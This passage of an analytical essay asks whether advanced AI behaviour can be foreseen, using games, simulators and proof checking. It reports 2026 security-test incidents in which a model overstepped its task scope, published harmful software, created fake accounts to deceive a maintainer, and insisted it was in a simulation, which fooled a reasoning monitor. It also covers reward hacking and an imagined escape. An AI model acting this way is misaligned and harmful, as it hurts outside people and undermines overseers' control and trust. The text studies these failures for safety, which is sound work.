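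One advantage of board games is that they can be simulated exactly. A Go program practises on a perfect copy of the game, so a plan that works in practice works in the match. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that perfect simulators are too expensive to build for most real problems. Developers can train a simulator from recorded data instead, but it will be wrong in places, and an agent that practises in it will learn the errors. If such a simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. The paper concludes that ordinary training in learned simulators will not produce the superhuman results that exact ones have made possible.

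*Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (2026) proposes having AI agents build and test computer games, then training other models on the faults the agents find. Lessons from one game engine carried over to two others after some adaptation. But the experiments involved no real robots, and the paper warns against taking them as evidence that the lessons transfer to the physical world.

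Poor simulators limit what machines can do, which supports the sceptics. They also mislead people who use them to find out what a machine will do. Even the people who built the hide-and-seek world did not know that an agent could ride a box.

Fast practice matters as much as accurate practice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. At an hour per attempt in the real world, one machine would need about 5,000 years to make as many. Their main example was driving. They wrote in 2023 that Waymo, Google's sister company, had worked on it for 14 years without matching human drivers. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so slow practice delayed the skill but did not prevent it.

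A computer can run and test a piece of software in seconds, so a model can practise writing software, or breaking into it, almost as easily as AlphaZero practised chess. On this point, the sceptics' reply is much stronger for factories and laboratories than for tasks that happen entirely inside a computer.

Low-stakes trials also helped people. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spot by playing about a million games against it, and their losses did not matter. Anyone looking for a similar flaw in a system that runs a power station could not let it fail a million times.

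A third advantage of games is that they have an unambiguous score. A short function can determine who won at Go, but no such function can determine whether a company was well run. Outside games, developers often use a measure that roughly tracks what they want, and a system trained on it may learn to improve the measure without doing what they want. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot, rewarded for reducing visible clutter, that hides things in the wrong cupboards. They stress that the same training process produces both discoveries and exploits. A vague score therefore makes superhuman skill harder to reach and unwelcome surprises more likely.

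Weaknesses are also harder to see in the open world, where most fields have no solver. The solver for Connect Four exposed mistakes in a program that seemed to play very well. Kong and colleagues suggest that systems in other fields may likewise look highly capable while failing at rare but important decisions.

A short list of legal moves helps people foresee what a game program can do. Schaeffer's team used that limit to prove that Chinook has an answer to every move, but no one can write such a list for an agent that sends emails and runs programs. In his entry on cognitive uncontainability, Yudkowsky adds that even noughts and crosses is played in the real world, where a program may have options beyond the legal moves. He imagines one that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

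No game program has done anything of the kind. AlphaGo could only output a point on the board, and nothing in its training could have taught it about bystanders. The rules of Go and the program's narrow connection to the world kept it contained. Agents that use a computer have a much wider connection, which developers gave them deliberately because it makes them useful.

Finally, the effects of a Go move stay on the board. Move 79 lost AlphaGo one game in a match it had already won. Actions in the open world have wider effects, which makes each surprise more serious but does not make surprises more frequent. It is also harder to learn from these surprises afterwards, because people can return to a Go position as often as they like but cannot rerun a week at a company.

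These differences weaken the claim that a system will be as superhuman in the world as KataGo is at Go, particularly in physical work. They are much weaker evidence that people will foresee what it does, because people lose the same advantages the machine does. The one exception is the short list of moves, which helped only the people.

### "Superintelligence is not omnipotence"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a second reply, which holds even if a system does become superhuman. They call AlphaZero godlike at chess, then argue that a large enough disadvantage would still defeat it. On the Elo scale, which measures chess strength, they put AlphaZero at about 3500 and a grandmaster at 2500. A pawn is worth roughly 200 points on this scale, so they estimate that losing the queen would cost AlphaZero about 2,000 and leave it playing like a club player rated 1500. By the standard Elo formula, the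 grandmaster would then score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1500 − 2500)/400)) ≈ 0.997

or 99.7% of the points.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that a limit exists, since a player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, but their number was wrong. Versions of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without a queen can now challenge masters, at least in fast games, which no 1500-rated player could do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the value of a pawn from ordinary games and assumed that it would hold for a program that had learned to exploit human mistakes.

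They expect physics to limit a superintelligence in the same way. However clever it is, it will need energy, and no heat engine can exceed the efficiency limit that Sadi Carnot worked out in the 19th century. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work. They therefore think a superintelligence's power stations would look familiar. If someone asked it for a fusion reactor, they expect it would start from known methods of confining the fuel, run imperfect simulations and then do experiments, as people do.

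The same physics limits air conditioners. When it is 35°C outside, no machine can keep a room at 20°C while removing more than about 20 units of heat for each unit of work. Someone who knew only this limit could rule out some results for every air conditioner, but could not draw a design for one. Similarly, an observer can use known laws to rule out some outcomes, but still has to guess at the moves.

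A limit offers little comfort if it leaves most dangerous actions possible. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine but not the theft of a password, which takes almost no energy. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument from Arbital, that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemists have tested that rule for centuries, but nobody has comparable laws for what a clever enough message can persuade a person to do.

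Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite some of the best evidence against their own view, a 1920 *New York Times* editorial declaring that a rocket could not work in space because it would have nothing to push against. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the *Times* printed a correction in 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the Moon. The laws involved were more than 200 years old, so the mistake was like that of the Go players who dismissed a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that people should never assume that no path exists because they can't imagine one. The same lesson should make Allyn-Feuer and Sanders less sure that a superintelligence's inventions would look familiar.

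### Proofs that nobody expected

In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians couldn't have predicted the steps, just as Go players couldn't have predicted AlphaGo's moves, but they didn't need to predict the steps to find out whether a proof was correct.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. To prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, a mathematician writes them as 2a and 2b, adds them to get 2a + 2b, and rewrites this as 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. The checker handles a proof of a million lines in the same way, whether a person, a program or luck produced it. If a line is wrong, the check fails and nothing else happens.

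In board games, a short list of possible moves always comes with an exact test of the result. Mathematics has no such list, because a proof can introduce any new object its author can define, but it does have an exact test that people can apply before they rely on the result. The 2026 proofs suggest that the test, rather than the short list of moves, makes surprise harmless. People can safely accept a long proof that passes the test, even if it is as hard to follow as one of Stiller's chess endings.

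The test covers only the statement as written. In Lean, if the author declares 3 and 5 to be natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A careless author could therefore obtain a valid proof that a − b + b does not always equal a. An AI system could exploit such a slip, much as the boat-race agent exploited the reappearing targets. People therefore still have to read the statement carefully, even if they never read the proof.

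A correct mathematical result can also do harm when people use it outside mathematics. A fast way to factor large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects bank payments, and the proof checker would still accept a valid proof that the method works.

Natural science falls between mathematics and the open world. Dharna and colleagues describe how an algorithm proposed quantum optics experiments that at first seemed impossible but that researchers later confirmed. They recommend letting AI make surprising suggestions and keeping those that pass a test. That works when the test is safe and comes before the action, but an agent that acts for hours without waiting for approval gives people no chance to test its ideas before it acts on them.

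### What was unforeseen in the 2026 security tests

The incidents of 2026 happened during "capture the flag" tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers use them to find out how much a model could help a hacker, and they usually switch off its safeguards to get a fair measurement.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, analysed four incidents from such tests in which Claude gained access to real outside systems. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly and left one open. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

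Mythos 5 also caused trouble at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

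This kind of harm was no surprise. Developers had already listed break-ins by AI as a danger, which is why the tests existed. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "a shift in the risk landscape", because the danger came from agents exceeding their authority rather than from people misusing them. Yet Google DeepMind's framework, for example, also lists models that act against their developers' intentions. These incidents combined two dangers that the lists had treated separately.

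The failure of a boundary was not surprising either, since people often misconfigure computers. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. But misconfiguration cannot explain what happened in Britain, where the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. The only boundary there was the scope of the task, which the model was supposed to respect.

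The best candidate for a real surprise is how the models behaved once they had reached the outside world. Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, which means that a model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could do harm. As an example of biased reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and made the evidence clearer, the model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

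Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models and concludes that the incidents are not a new kind of misalignment. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the UK institute called the behaviour it had seen "novel and potentially deceptive". Both judgements can be right because they concern different incidents. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in its four cases, while the fake accounts in the British case were meant to deceive a real person.

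Even if the faults were familiar, nobody had predicted how serious they would be. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

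KataGo had a similar weakness, which was rare in ordinary play but frequent once an opponent knew how to produce it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which it had attacked outsiders, or one in 23,500. In the British test the rate was about one in five. The models and tasks differed, so the rates don't allow a fair comparison of models, but they show that an average over many tests is a poor guide to what happens in an unusual one.

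At a rate of one in five runs, the conduct would have been easy to discover in advance, since ten runs under the same conditions would have had about a 90% chance of showing it at least once. But the test involved real people, so running it was itself the incident. A simulation avoids this problem, but it is unclear what it measures. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

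Asking the model beforehand would not have settled the question either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to treat such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when a model writes that nothing is real.

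Investigators could read what the models did in these incidents and follow each step, and human criminals already use the same methods. In that respect the incidents differ from the air conditioner, and they did not require a system smarter than its makers. They support a more modest claim, that people can know about a danger, test for it and still fail to foresee how a system will behave in a situation they have not tried.

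The investigators needed two attempts to explain the behaviour. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to think its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Kasparov had made a similar mistake when he inferred from one sacrifice how Deep Blue must be thinking.

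### Commitments made in advance

A safety policy is a promise to act when a condition is met. The condition may refer to a strategy, an ability or an outcome, and the three require very different amounts of foresight.

Suppose a testing institute had promised to halt its work if a model tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. That condition would have caught the worst of the British runs, but it would have missed a model that guessed passwords instead. To be safe with such conditions, the institute would have to think of every strategy that matters. The game evidence suggests that it would overlook some, as good Go players would have overlooked the cyclic attack.

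A promise to halt whenever data unexpectedly leave the test network does not require a list of the strategies an AI might use. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July by noticing unusual transfers out of its research systems, without having to guess what the agents were doing. By contrast, Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

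Waiting for an outcome may mean acting only after it has done damage. Thresholds based on ability can take effect earlier, because a developer can measure how well a model hacks before anyone connects it to anything. The developer doesn't need to know which system the model would attack or how. But the measurement has to be accurate, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

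The problems in 2026 came from the models' conduct as well as their ability. Anthropic knew that its models could hack, but not how readily they would do so outside the exercise. Under a policy with thresholds only for ability, evaluators could have measured Mythos 5's skill perfectly and still missed this. The policy would also need a condition about conduct, such as a limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions in tests, and that works only if the tests include the right situations.

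Broad conditions need less foresight but set off more false alarms. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for any sign of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. A developer that had promised to stop work at every flag could not have kept training models, so in practice someone has to narrow the condition by judging what danger looks like.

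A physical barrier requires even less foresight than an alarm. The UK institute now says that its test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". If a computer has no connection to the outside, its owners needn't predict what a model on it will try, just as the second player in the match game needn't predict how many matches the opponent will take. This works only while the barrier holds, and Anthropic had believed that its own tests were cut off. Isolation is also no use once a developer wants the model to do a job in the world.

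Rules tied to outcomes or abilities don't help with a harm that nobody has thought to name. Early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. An outcome-based rule to withdraw any gas that poisoned or burned its users would have worked even for gases that nobody had invented yet. But it would also have allowed the chlorofluorocarbons that manufacturers introduced around 1930, because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases were rising into the upper atmosphere and could destroy the ozone layer.
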